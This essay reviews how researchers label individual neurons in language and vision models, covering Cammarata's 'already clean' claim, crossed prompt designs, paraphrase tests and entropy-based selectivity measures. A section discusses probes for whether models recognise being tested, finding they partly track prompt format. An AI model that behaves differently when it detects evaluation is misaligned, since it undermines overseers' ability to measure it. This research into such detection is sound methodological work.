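Nick Cammarata, one of the 2023 team, now argues that most neurons are much easier to understand than that study implied. He presents this as a working hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by the interpretability company Goodfire on 15 October 2026. From a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

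His best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model from 2014. The neuron responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and for years researchers cited it as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape, which a pointed face shares with a car seen at an angle. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, and that rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. Because the new description covers these other images and predicts which ones should suppress the neuron, it is more than a looser name for the cat and car pictures.

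Cammarata thinks such neurons develop through what he calls "recursive generalization", in which a neuron learns to detect things related to what it already detects, then things related to those. One neuron detected the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Under superposition, the new things a neuron learns to detect would have little to do with what it already detects.

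On the definitions used here, the evidence for the "iy" neuron supports a phrasing label. All three triggers are strings of letters. The link from "iy" to "diy" is spelling, and the link from "diy" to "do it yourself" is meaning, but a neuron that responds to an abbreviation and its expansion could still be following two fixed wordings. Two further tests would help to settle the label:

- If the neuron responds to "we tiled the bathroom ourselves", it follows the subject of home repairs as well as particular words.
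- If it also responds to "Riyadh", the spelling still matters, and the neuron is both phrasing-driven and thematic.

A study limited to text about home improvement would find this neuron active on "DIY" and "do it yourself" but perhaps not on questions about hiring a builder. The neuron would look selective for the do-it-yourself sub-type, and without unrelated text the study would miss its response to "iy".

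Recognising what the triggers share can also take work. In a frontier language model, Cammarata found a neuron that responded mostly to "pr", but also to encoded web addresses and some Bengali. The mix looked arbitrary until he decoded the addresses, which contained "pr" words, and translated the Bengali, which also led back to "pr". A coder who read only the visible text would have called the neuron polysemantic, though a lexical label fits it better. A model that can decode the strings and read Bengali has an advantage over most human readers here.

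### Objections and later evidence

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the criterion for a single meaning is too loose. According to IBTimes UK, he finds the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he also doubts that understanding some of what a neuron does guarantees a complete picture.

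In the "iy" neuron's chain, for example, each link is short, but "iy" and "do it yourself" share neither spelling nor subject. With enough short links, a reader could connect almost any two things and report that the neuron has one main job. An audit that allows related offshoots therefore needs to limit what counts as "related", because otherwise the 90% figure partly depends on how good the reader is at finding connections.

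Cammarata would answer that the lack of a good explanation often reflects the observer rather than the neuron. He made a concession on the V-shape example, though. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a revision of 30 October clarifies that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape. This is compatible with both readings, because "V shapes" describes what the examples share, while "cats and cars" describes what later layers might use the neuron for.

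A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), clusters the subcircuits in which a neuron takes part into modes. These subcircuits are the small sets of connected units involved when the neuron is active. The paper distinguishes neurons with one mode, mostly one, and several. This makes "main job" more definite, because two kinds of text belong together if the model handles them through similar connections, whether or not a reader sees the resemblance.

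They also test written descriptions by using them for four tasks: picking out text that activates the neuron (detection), predicting its activations (simulation), assigning activating text to the right mode, and writing new text to activate the neuron. The last test best separates theme from phrasing, because the writer can deliberately avoid the words in the original examples.

One of their neurons responds to Colorado and has a rare mode for "tornado". Both words end in "ado", so spelling may again link the main theme to its offshoot. A reader of the top 25 examples might see only Colorado and call the neuron selective for one state. The tornado mode would appear only in a larger sample or in a test with similarly spelled words.

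*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by inneratom-ai (2026), also addresses the companion paper's claim that only a few neurons matter at any one token. Tigges and colleagues tested this claim on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which passes each token through only some of its MLP blocks. At each token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen blocks and set the rest to zero, leaving one always-active block untouched. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

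inneratom-ai measured the share of neurons that 23 open models had to keep to stay within the same limit on error. In all four families of non-mixture models, larger models needed a smaller share. In Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons needed per token rose, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

This is compatible with the 90% estimate, because a model could need many neurons at once even if each had a single function. It matters for labelling because, if more than a fifth of the neurons must stay active at a given token, many probably contribute at moderate activations, below the top of their own range, where a description based on top-activating examples has not been tested.

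### Why 1.7%, 70% and 90% are not one trend

Press reports compare the 2023 result with a new figure for the same model, GPT-2 XL. According to Hindustan Times, Cammarata, working with modern AI tools, now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons have one main meaning. Readers could easily take these two percentages and the estimate for Qwen3-32B as a sign of steady progress.

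| Share | Model | What the share refers to | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | GPT-2 XL | All 307,200 neurons | GPT-4's description accounts for more than half of the variation in activation |
| About 70% | GPT-2 XL | A random sample of 500 neurons | One main meaning |
| About 90% | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles | One main job, with small related offshoots allowed |

Sampling error cannot explain the gap between 1.7% and 70%, since a sample of 500 gives a margin of only about four percentage points. Both figures are for the same model, so the difference must come from better tools, a different requirement, or both. A neuron can easily meet one requirement and fail the other. For example, if a neuron responds only to medical text but much more strongly to some medical texts than to others, "medical text" describes fairly well what it responds to but poorly predicts how strongly it activates.

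The 70% and 90% figures come from different models and count different units. In GPT-2 XL, negative activations stay close to zero, so a neuron has in effect one pole to explain. In Qwen3-32B, a neuron with dosage questions on its positive pole and chess notation on its negative pole would count as two poles with one job each. If 90% of poles have one job and a neuron's two poles are independent, about 81% of neurons have a single job on each pole, and those two jobs may still differ. Part of the increase could still be real, since Cammarata argues that larger models learn narrower neurons that are easier to recognise.

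*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* identifies at least five criteria by which researchers call a unit monosemantic (having one meaning): it responds to a coherent set of inputs, it reliably detects a particular concept, a short description covers its behaviour, it has a single causal role, or it cannot be split into smaller components. A unit can meet one criterion and fail another. For example, the V-shape neuron responds to a coherent set of images but would be an unreliable detector of cats. A reported percentage of monosemantic neurons is therefore hard to interpret unless the study states which criterion it used.

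### Choosing how broad a category may be

The same choice affects the three labels. *polysemanticity is a misnomer*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates it with the word "gate". People whose culture has separate concepts for pedestrian gates and vehicle gates might think the English word has two meanings, while English speakers see one. The word is the same in both cases, and only the categories of the people describing it differ.

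Neuron 8893 can serve as an example, if we assume that NeuronScope's descriptions are right and that the neuron responds about equally to each kind of code:

| How the researcher divides the texts | Label for the neuron |
|---|---|
| Comments, added lines, unfinished code and so on, each as a separate theme | Polysemantic |
| One theme, programming, with those kinds of code as sub-types | Generalist |
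| One theme, written text, with code, news and conversation as sub-types | Sub-type selective, for code |

Widening the theme changes a neuron's label from polysemantic to generalist and then to selective. A team could therefore raise its count of selective neurons by defining sub-types more broadly. It could do this without noticing if it widened a sub-type each time a neuron responded to something slightly outside it.

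The researcher should therefore fix the theme and its sub-types in the codebook before any human or model reads the examples. A description may still need broadening later. Cammarata finds it helpful to ask how he would describe a neuron if he couldn't use groups of nouns, which is a good way to move from "cats and cars" to "V shapes". But more abstract descriptions also cover more text, so the researcher should check that the neuron activates on examples that only the broader description covers, and stays inactive on near misses that it excludes. For example, "V shapes" passes if the neuron activates on the corner of a pool table and not on a round face, but "do-it-yourself projects" fails if the neuron doesn't activate on any project described in other words.

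A control can show how lenient the describer is. Tigges and colleagues use random directions (arbitrary combinations of neurons) as baselines, which serve the same purpose as random lists of texts do for human coders.

The report on each neuron can then include the narrowest description that fits most of the activating text, the broadest that still excludes the near misses, and the share of activating text that belongs to each offshoot. Calling the "iy" neuron a spelling neuron would lose very little if "do it yourself" made up 2% of the text that activates it. At 40%, the label would leave out much of what the neuron responds to, even if "one main job" still seemed a fair summary.

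## Prompts that vary theme and wording separately

To test whether a neuron responds to a sub-type or to the phrasing, a researcher needs some prompts that change only the sub-type and others that change only the phrasing. The smallest complete design has two sub-types and two phrasings. For example, sub-type A could be dosage and B symptoms, while phrasing X opens with "Can you explain" and phrasing Y with "I'd like to know". The table gives invented mean activations for three neurons.

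| Neuron | AX | AY | BX | BY | Sub-type effect | Phrasing effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-type selective | 4.0 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 0.2 |
| Lexical-phrasing | 4.0 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3.6 |
| Generalist | 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The sub-type effect is the mean of the two A columns minus the mean of the two B columns. The phrasing effect is the mean of the two X columns minus the mean of the two Y columns. For the selective neuron:

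sub-type effect = (4.0 + 3.8)/2 − (0.4 + 0.2)/2 = 3.6

phrasing effect = (4.0 + 0.4)/2 − (3.8 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2

Both effects are close to zero for the generalist. It counts as a generalist for medicine because it averages 3.0 on the medical prompts and only 0.2 on unrelated text.

Now suppose the dataset contains only AX and BY, perhaps because the dosage questions came from one website and the symptom questions from another. The selective neuron and the phrasing neuron then both average 4.0 on dosage questions and 0.2 on symptom questions.

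The full design also reveals neurons that fit neither label. A neuron with 4.0 on AX and 0.2 in the other three cells responds to dosage questions only in one phrasing. Its theme and wording effects are both 1.9, which could look like separate moderate preferences for dosage and for the wording. The researcher should therefore report all four means as well as the two effects.

### A confounded comparison in practice

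Research on whether language models recognise when they are being tested has run into this problem. Researchers usually train a probe, a simple classifier on the model's activations, to separate test prompts from ordinary user messages. But most test prompts are formatted as benchmark questions, often with multiple-choice answers, and most user messages are informal. The training data therefore contains only the AX and BY cells.

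Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with both test prompts and user messages, each in benchmark and conversational format. A probe trained the usual way, on benchmark-format tests and conversational user messages, classified 94.5% of user messages as tests after a language model had rewritten them in benchmark format, but none of the conversational test prompts. After training on all four combinations, the probe misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten messages as tests and recognised every conversational test prompt.

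The second probe could have succeeded by learning to recognise where the prompts came from, because each cell had its own source. All the conversational test prompts came from one dataset of dialogues, and one model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote all the benchmark-style user messages. A neuron study would have the same problem if one person wrote the AX prompts and another wrote the AY prompts, since the writers' habits would vary with the phrasing.

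### Same word or same meaning

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, applied a crossed design to individual neurons. They wanted to know why a neuron might respond both to "bank" as a lender and to "bank" as the side of a river. Researchers often count such a neuron as polysemantic and take it as evidence of superposition, but it may simply respond to the word. To separate word from meaning, they compared pairs of sentences of four kinds:

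| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" as a lender in both | "bank" as a lender, "bank" as a riverside |
| Different word | "bank" and a synonym | Two unrelated words |

The sentences came from SemCor, a collection in which people have tagged words with their dictionary senses. The study used 407 nouns and verbs, each with two clearly different senses and between 5 and 15 sentences per sense. It covered nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. For each sentence, the researchers recorded the activations of the MLP neurons at the last token of the chosen word, then measured how similar the activation patterns were for the two sentences in each pair.

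In all nine models, sentences that shared only a word produced more similar activations than sentences that shared only a meaning. The researchers express the difference as a lexical contribution ratio:

R_lex = (same word only − same meaning only) / (both the same − both different)

Each term is a mean similarity. A ratio of 0 means word and meaning contribute equally, and a ratio of 1 means only the word contributes. If the two contributions add up, the word's share is (1 + R_lex)/2. In GPT-2 the ratio fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the word's share fell from about 87% to about 65%. This agrees with Geva and colleagues' finding that wording matters most in the lower layers.

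The ratio does not always fall with depth. In ELECTRA, it dropped from 0.69 to 0.25 by the middle layers, then rose to 0.54 in the last. The researchers also repeated the comparison on Wikipedia sentences for 20 nouns. The shared word again mattered more than the shared meaning at every layer, but GPT-2's ratio was much higher, at 0.98 in the first layer and 0.57 in the last.

High ratios arise partly because the researchers measured at the shared word itself. Two sentences that share a word also share the vector with which the model starts processing that token. In GPT-2, these starting vectors alone give a ratio of 0.71, slightly below the first layer's 0.74 and above every later layer's. Seven of the nine models also process text only from left to right. At "bank" in "they sat on the bank of the river", such a model has not yet processed "river", so its neurons may fail to separate the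 two senses of "bank".

### Sorting individual neurons by sense

To classify single neurons, Ait Hou and Hwa used a Sense Selectivity Index (SSI), which is Cohen's d without its sign (other studies use entropy):

SSI = |mean activation on sense A − mean activation on sense B| / pooled standard deviation

A neuron counted as sense-selective for a word if its SSI was above 2, and as sense-blind if its SSI was below 0.5 and its activation was above the median. In each layer of GPT-2, only 0.72% to 0.88% of the neurons were sense-selective, or about 22 to 27 out of 3,072.

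Some of these may be chance results. If activations are roughly normally distributed, a neuron that does not distinguish the senses will exceed an SSI of 2 about three times in 10,000 with ten sentences per sense, and more than once in 100 with five. For the words with the fewest sentences, chance alone could produce as many "selective" neurons as the study found. Shuffling the sense tags and recalculating the index would show how many to expect by chance.

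The researchers also searched, without using the sense tags, for form detectors, which are neurons that respond reliably to one word. They ranked neurons by how stable their activation was across all sentences containing the word and how much it differed from their activation on other words. In GPT-2, 67.3% of the form detectors were sense-blind and 0.1% were sense-selective. The sense-blind share is close to what pure word detectors would give, because with ten sentences per sense, a neuron that does not distinguish the senses scores below 0.5 about 72% of the time. However, the ranking is somewhat biased toward this result, because a neuron that is active for one sense and inactive for the other has an unstable activation and is less likely to qualify as a form detector.

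In a further check, probes identified the sense of a word 91.1% of the time from sense-selective neurons, 68.9% from random neurons and 41.9% from sense-blind ones. They identified the word itself about 85% of the time from every group. But in a separate test on the 20 Wikipedia nouns, a classifier identified the sense 83.6% of the time from the less selective neurons, against 89.8% from the most selective quarter. Part of that 83.6% could come from guessing the more common sense. Neurons with little individual preference could also carry a good deal of information about sense when a classifier combines them, so "sense-blind" is a safer description of one neuron than of a group.

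### What happened when the neurons were removed

At the position of the chosen word, Ait Hou and Hwa then replaced the activations of selected neurons across all layers of GPT-2 with their averages. They did this for 53 words, with 142 neurons in each group, and measured the change in perplexity, which is higher when the model predicts a text less well. Specificity is the absolute difference between the changes for the two senses.

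| Neurons replaced | Selective for sense A | Selective for sense B | Sense-blind | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change on sense-A text | +0.55 | +0.10 | −0.07 | −0.64 |
| Change on sense-B text | −0.10 | +2.62 | +0.17 | −0.32 |
| Specificity | 0.66 | 2.52 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

Ait Hou and Hwa report that replacing sense-selective neurons was 6.6 times as specific as replacing sense-blind ones. This figure is the average of 0.66 (sense A) and 2.52 (sense B), divided by 0.24, so it depends heavily on sense B. The result for sense A is weak because replacing random neurons changed perplexity on sense-A text more (0.64) than replacing the neurons selective for that sense (0.55).

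All the changes in perplexity were under 3 points. In models of up to 345 million parameters, replacing selective neurons altered predictions 3 to 5 times as much as replacing the same number of sense-blind or random ones. At 12 to 13 billion parameters, the factor was only 1.2 to 2.1. The experiment supports a functional difference between the groups in small models, but the study's main evidence is the comparison of the four kinds of sentence pair.

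### Feature 5132 and the limits of the design

SAE features showed the same pattern. Between 18% and 36% of the features active for an ambiguous word did not distinguish its senses, and the share was nearly the same in an SAE with four times as many features. The main example is feature 5132 in an SAE trained on GPT-2. Its automatic label is "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale", but it is active on 47.5% of all inputs and responds about equally to both senses of 232 different words, including "foot", "church", "dance" and "cell".

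Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that the feature encodes lexical form. The evidence shows that its label is wrong, but not that the feature responds to particular words. A feature that is active on almost half of all inputs will respond to both senses of many words simply because it is active so often. Under the definitions used here, it looks more like a very broad generalist than a lexical-phrasing unit. To justify a phrasing label, the researcher must show both that sense selectivity is low and that the response is weaker when the word is absent.

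High sense selectivity is also not enough to label a neuron sub-type selective. The index compares two senses of the same word, so a neuron could score above 2 by responding to "bank" after "savings" but not after "river", whether or not it also responds to "lender". The study could test synonyms for only 251 of its 407 words because the others had no synonym with enough sentences in SemCor.

The larger limit is that the design separates a word's form from its sense, while a researcher with themed prompts usually has to separate a sentence template from a theme. A template can span a dozen tokens, with changing words in its slots. The logic of the four cells still applies to templates and themes, but the percentages don't carry over.

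### When templates and subjects go together in training

Templates can be a confound inside the model as well as in the prompts. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the language model OLMo 2 on facts in which every subject area had its own sentence template, defined as a sequence of parts of speech. The 7-billion-parameter version then completed 92% of facts correctly in their usual template, but only 51% in a template from another subject area. When the researchers kept the usual template and replaced key words with antonyms, accuracy was still 90%. The model had learned to rely on the template as a cue to the subject area.

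This was an artificial case, because ordinary text never ties each subject to one template. Shaib and colleagues also tested OLMo 2 on prompts resembling its original training data, where subject and template are less closely linked. Accuracy at judging the sentiment of posts fell from 85% to 48% when the posts appeared in templates from other tasks, even though the prompts kept their meaning. Shaib and colleagues did not examine neurons in either experiment, but their results make it plausible that a model trained on many dosage questions of the form "how many milligrams" has neurons that respond to the combination of subject and wording, like the invented neuron that was active only on AX.

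Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, studied circuits, the small sets of internal connections that largely account for a model's behaviour on a task. They found a circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts, which were written in several templates. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between the groups, although the grammatical task was the same.

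Their units are connections between components, so the result doesn't show how many neurons depend on a template, but it does illustrate the danger of averaging over templates. A neuron that activates at 4 in five templates and 0 in five others has the same average as one that activates at 2 in all ten. Wu and colleagues also point out that the number of possible templates is practically unlimited, so nobody can test them all. A claim that a neuron responds regardless of wording therefore covers only the kinds of wording that the researcher tried.

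### Prompts drawn from a declared distribution

Handwritten templates control the wording but may not resemble ordinary text, while passages from a corpus are natural but vary in uncontrolled ways. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) proposes a compromise for studying neurons in OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for programming. A program generates each prompt by drawing the surrounding features, such as names, nesting, length and nearby commands, at the rates found in 253,398 Python files. It records every draw, so other researchers know which population of prompts the results describe.

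Each element of the Python language, such as the "for" loop, has three sets of prompts:

- Set A contains the element in its role, such as "for" starting a loop.
- Set B contains the same token in another role, such as "for" in a comment or a text string.
- Set C is ordinary code, chosen without regard to the element.

Set C shows how strongly each neuron usually responds and how much it varies. If μ and σ are the neuron's mean and standard deviation on set C at the same kind of position in the text, an activation x becomes

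z = (x − μ) / σ

The neuron's entry in the profile is its mean z on set A minus its mean z on set B. An entry of 2 means the neuron responds to the role two of its own standard deviations more strongly than to the token alone. Dividing by σ makes entries comparable across neurons, since one neuron may vary by tenths and another by tens.

The generator also makes a second set of prompts that keeps the same basic code shapes but changes their surroundings. The difference between the profiles from the two sets is the unit of noise. If two elements differ by less than this unit, the choice of prompts alone could explain the difference.

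The measurements were stable. Across 188 elements, the profiles from the two batteries had a median cosine similarity of 0.986, where 1 means identical in direction. About 56 prompts per set usually gave nearly the same result as 720. Wilam also shuffled the labels of sets A and B, and the real profile was a median of 10.7 times as large as the 95th percentile of the shuffled ones.

Python uses "for" both in loops and in comprehensions, which build a list in a single line. For each role, Wilam took the 5% of neurons with the largest entries. The two groups shared about a quarter of their neurons, compared with 5% by chance and 87% for two batteries of the same element. The model also has separate tokens for an indented "for" and one at the start of a line, though both have the same role. The groups for those two tokens shared 49%. Most of these neurons therefore depended on neither the token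 alone nor the role alone, and a study that allowed only "lexical" and "thematic" as labels would have described many of them badly.

Wilam also set the top 5% of neurons to zero for each of 16 elements and measured the model's prediction error where the grammar fixes the next token. In the final model, this raised the error more than zeroing random sets of the same size did in 14 of the 16 cases, by a median of 0.40 nats (units of error based on the natural logarithm).

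The method still left confounds. For eight elements, including "for" and "if", sets A and B were meant to contain neighbouring commands at rates within 15 percentage points of each other, but the largest differences were between 19 and 68 points. Changing the proportions of the recorded features also moved the profiles by a median of 2.3 units of noise. The choice of population therefore affected the result more than the particular prompts drawn from it, and detecting this required the record of draws. The noise unit is too small for some purposes because the two batteries share their basic code shapes.

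The three sets, the second battery and the shuffled labels also work for natural language. For dosage, set A could hold questions that use the word "dose" to ask how much to take, set B sentences such as "she needed a dose of fresh air", and set C ordinary questions. Roles are harder to label than in code. A parser can determine whether "for" starts a loop, but people or a language model must judge whether a question is about dosage, with the same kinds of disagreement as in thematic coding. The researcher would also need dosage questions without the word "dose", since every prompt in set A contains it. Subtracting set B removes the general response to "dose", but a neuron that responds only to the phrase "what dose should I take" would still get a large entry.

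### How many phrasings are enough

Two phrasings can show that wording matters, but they are a poor sample of the ways people ask questions. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much the choice of wording matters, again in a study of whether models recognise tests. The study analysed directions in a model's activations, each calculated as the average activation on prompts that announce a test minus the average on prompts that suggest ordinary use. Noël wrote six wordings of each kind, paired them in all 36 ways, and placed identical tasks inside them.

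Two directions calculated from the same wordings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different wordings had a similarity of only 0.37. Across four sizes of the model Qwen2.5, changing only the wording for ordinary use moved the correlation between model size and the reported score from +0.94 to −0.82. Depending on the wording, a researcher could have concluded that awareness of testing rises or falls with model size.

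A simplified calculation shows why more questions in the same phrasing don't help. Suppose a researcher estimates how much more a neuron responds to dosage than to symptoms, using k phrasings with n different questions in each. The variance of the estimate is

variance = (variance between phrasings)/k + (variance between questions)/(k × n)

If the variance between phrasings and the variance between questions within a phrasing are both 1, a hundred questions in one phrasing give a standard error of about 1.0, while ten questions in each of ten phrasings give about 0.33 with the same number of prompts. Adding questions to each phrasing reduces only the part of the error that comes from differences between questions.

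Noël estimates that a reliable comparison between models would need about nine or ten wordings if the models differ as much as published results imply. With the smaller differences measured among the Qwen2.5 models, no number of wordings would have been enough. These figures apply to comparisons between models, not neurons, but a neuron study can estimate its own variances from a pilot and choose k accordingly. It should also report the result for each wording, as Noël recommends, so that readers can see whether the overall result depends on one of them.

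Noël also checked the prompts without using a language model. A classifier that used only word counts separated the test prompts from the ordinary ones with an AUC of 0.993, while length alone gave 0.595. In a study of medical questions, word counts will always separate dosage from symptoms, because the subjects have different vocabularies. The check is more useful if the researcher first removes subject-specific words, such as "tablet" and "fever". If the remaining words still predict the sub-type, the phrasings are unevenly distributed across sub-types and the prompts need rewriting.

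### Writing the prompts

In a crossed-template design, the researcher writes sentence frames that suit every sub-type and fills each frame with the same set of contents. Three sub-types, ten frames and ten medicines give 300 prompts. *Neural FOXP2* (2026) uses a similar method to compare languages, varying only the language while keeping each prompt's intent, names and numbers fixed, and excluding pairs whose lengths differ greatly. However, frames that suit dosage and symptoms equally well tend to be vague and can sound unnatural. For example, most people wouldn't use "What should I know about" to ask how many tablets to take.

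Paraphrase sets allow more natural wording. *Invariant Features in Language Models* (2026) states the requirement formally. If x₁ and x₂ are paraphrases, x₃ has a different meaning, and Φ is the model's representation of a text, then

Φ(x₁) ≈ Φ(x₂) and Φ(x₁) ≉ Φ(x₃)

For a single neuron, Φ is its activation. The second condition is essential, since a neuron that is active on everything meets the first.

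*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) turns the two conditions into a measure for SAE features. Retention is the share of texts activating a feature that still activate it when paraphrased. Mismatch activation is how often a paraphrase of a different text activates the feature. If a neuron had a retention of 90% and a mismatch activation of 85%, the gap of 5 points would be little evidence that it responds to meaning. With a mismatch activation of 10%, the gap would be 80 points.

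A paraphrase of a randomly chosen text is an easy negative, because it usually differs in both subject and wording. Matched negatives keep the wording and change the meaning. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) starts from 3,900 pairs of sentences that people had judged equivalent, and uses a language model to write a further sentence for each pair with the same grammatical structure and a different meaning. For the neurons discussed here, four prompts illustrate the idea:

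| Prompt | Selective for dosage | Responds to "how much" | Generalist for medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much ibuprofen should I take? | Active | Active | Active |
| Is one ibuprofen tablet enough? | Active | Inactive | Active |
| How much pain is normal with a sprain? | Inactive | Active | Active |
| How much luggage should I take? | Inactive | Active | Inactive |

Each neuron has a different pattern across the four rows. A neuron that responds to "ibuprofen" would be active only on the first two, like the dosage neuron, so the researcher also has to vary the medicine. Any word that appears in every paraphrase remains a possible explanation for the neuron's activity.

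Paraphrases can also change more than the wording. "What is the maximum dose of ibuprofen?" asks about a safety limit, while the first prompt asks about a normal dose. A neuron that responds less to this paraphrase may depend on the original wording, or it may respond to ordinary dosing but not to overdoses. A more technical paraphrase may suggest that a nurse is asking rather than a patient. Shaib and colleagues acknowledge that sentence structure and meaning can't be completely separated, so every paraphrase test has some of this ambiguity.

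Language models add further changes when they write the paraphrases. Devbunova found that some of the rewritten user messages included answers that were not in the originals. After the clean-up, the first probe classified 94–95% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests, up from 55–70%, so the added answers had hidden a large part of the effect. For *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, people checked every generated paraphrase for changes in meaning. In a neuron study, the checker should also assign each paraphrase to a sub-type before seeing any activations. Otherwise, they may be tempted to discard a paraphrase as inaccurate because the neuron didn't respond to it.

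Length also needs to be controlled, because if the researcher reduces each text to its highest activation, longer texts have more tokens at which a high value could occur. In Devbunova's data, the benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters and the user messages 113. Devbunova corrected this by choosing user messages whose lengths matched those of the benchmark questions. This leaves the wording of each prompt unchanged, whereas padding the shorter prompts would add text that a neuron might respond to.

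## Measures of selectivity and breadth

Once every text in a corpus is labelled, for example by sub-type, a researcher can classify neurons by calculation instead of by reading. The calculation uses all the texts rather than the top 25, and anyone who repeats it on the same corpus will get the same result. People still have to choose the categories, label the texts and decide how strong a preference counts as selective.

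Most work on such measures concerns multilingual models and uses languages as the categories. Languages are easy to label because readers rarely disagree about which one a text is in.

### Turning activation rates into one number

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced Language Activation Probability Entropy (LAPE), which many later studies use. Entropy measures how evenly something is spread over a set of categories. The calculation has three steps:

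1. For each category k, find the activation rate p_k, which is the share of its tokens on which the neuron's activation is above zero.
2. Divide each rate by the sum of the rates, so that the resulting shares q_k add up to 1.
3. Calculate the entropy of the shares:

LAPE = −Σ q_k ln q_k

Suppose the categories are questions about dosage, symptoms, side effects and drug interactions. A neuron is active on 40% of the tokens in dosage questions and 2% of the tokens in each of the others. The rates add up to 0.46, so the shares are 0.87 for dosage and 0.043 for each of the rest:

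LAPE = −0.87 ln 0.87 − 3 × 0.043 ln 0.043 ≈ 0.12 + 0.41 = 0.53 nats

| Neuron | Activation rates | LAPE | e to the power of LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.53 | 1.7 |
| B | 0.40, 0.40, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.88 | 2.4 |
| C | 0.40, 0.38, 0.41, 0.39 | 1.39 | 4.0 |
| D | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 1.39 | 4.0 |

The last column gives the effective number of categories the neuron responds to, which is easier to interpret than the entropy. The maximum LAPE is the natural logarithm of the number of categories. It is 1.39 for four categories, 1.95 for the seven languages in Tang and colleagues' study and 3.04 for 21 languages, so raw values aren't comparable between studies with different numbers of categories.

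Neurons C and D have the same LAPE, but only C is a plausible generalist, because D is almost inactive on all four sub-types. A generalist label therefore requires a high activation rate and high entropy, as well as the comparison with unrelated text.

### Filtering out rarely active neurons

LAPE depends only on the proportions between the rates. A neuron with rates of 0.0004, 0.00002, 0.00002 and 0.00002 has the same LAPE as neuron A, though it hardly ever activates.

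Chance makes this worse. Suppose a neuron is active on only three tokens in the corpus and has no preference among four equally large categories. The three tokens have a 1 in 16 chance of all falling in the same category, in which case the neuron's LAPE is 0, lower than A's. Out of 10,000 such neurons, about 625 would appear perfectly selective, and a ranking by LAPE alone would put them at the top.

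Tang and colleagues therefore kept only neurons whose activation rate in at least one language was above the 95th percentile of all rates. For the largest LLaMA-2 model, this threshold was 0.515. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) applied LAPE to programming languages and found similar thresholds for its two models, 0.531 and 0.554.

Such a filter passes only neurons that are active on more than half of the tokens in some category. This is reasonable for languages, because nearly every token of a French text is evidence that the text is French, but it is far too strict for themes. Neuron A would fail, and so would a neuron that responds to every dosage question but only at the amount, because the amount in "Can I take 400 milligrams before bed?" takes up two or three of about ten tokens.

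For themed prompts, counting prompts makes more sense than counting tokens. The researcher can set a threshold for each neuron, such as the level its highest activation exceeds in only 1% of unrelated texts of similar length, and count the prompts in each sub-type where the neuron's activation exceeds it. The filter can then be a minimum number of prompts, such as 20.

### What counts as a language-specific neuron

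After filtering, Tang and colleagues selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest LAPE, which gave about 23,000 of the 2.29 million neurons in the largest LLaMA-2 model. The cut-off fixed this total in advance, so it is not a finding about the model.

The counts for each language are more informative. English had only 836 neurons, and each of the other six languages had between 4,980 and 6,154. The counts total about 34,500, so the average "language-specific" neuron belonged to 1.5 languages. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) notes that the method counts a neuron as specific to several languages if its LAPE is low enough. Similarly, neuron B could appear in lists of both dosage neurons and symptom neurons.

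Whether a neuron appears selective also depends on the other categories in the study. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) applied LAPE to 21 languages in *Language Arithmetics*. In Llama 3.1 8B, Swedish and Danish shared 290 neurons, about three quarters of those selected for each. If the corpus had included Swedish but no Danish or other related language, many of these neurons would have looked specific to Swedish. In a medical study, a neuron that responds to quantities might look selective for dosage because no other sub-type mentions quantities. Adding questions about blood test results, which also include quantities, would reveal the mistake.

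### Comparing how strongly a neuron responds

LAPE depends only on how often a neuron's activation is above zero. A neuron that is always above zero but averages 5 on dosage questions and 1 on all others therefore has the maximum LAPE, even though it is clearly selective.

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the rates with the full distribution of values. For each neuron and each language, the researchers made a histogram of the neuron's values. They then measured the area shared by the histograms of each pair of languages, k and m:

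overlap(k, m) = ∫ min(f_k(v), f_m(v)) dv

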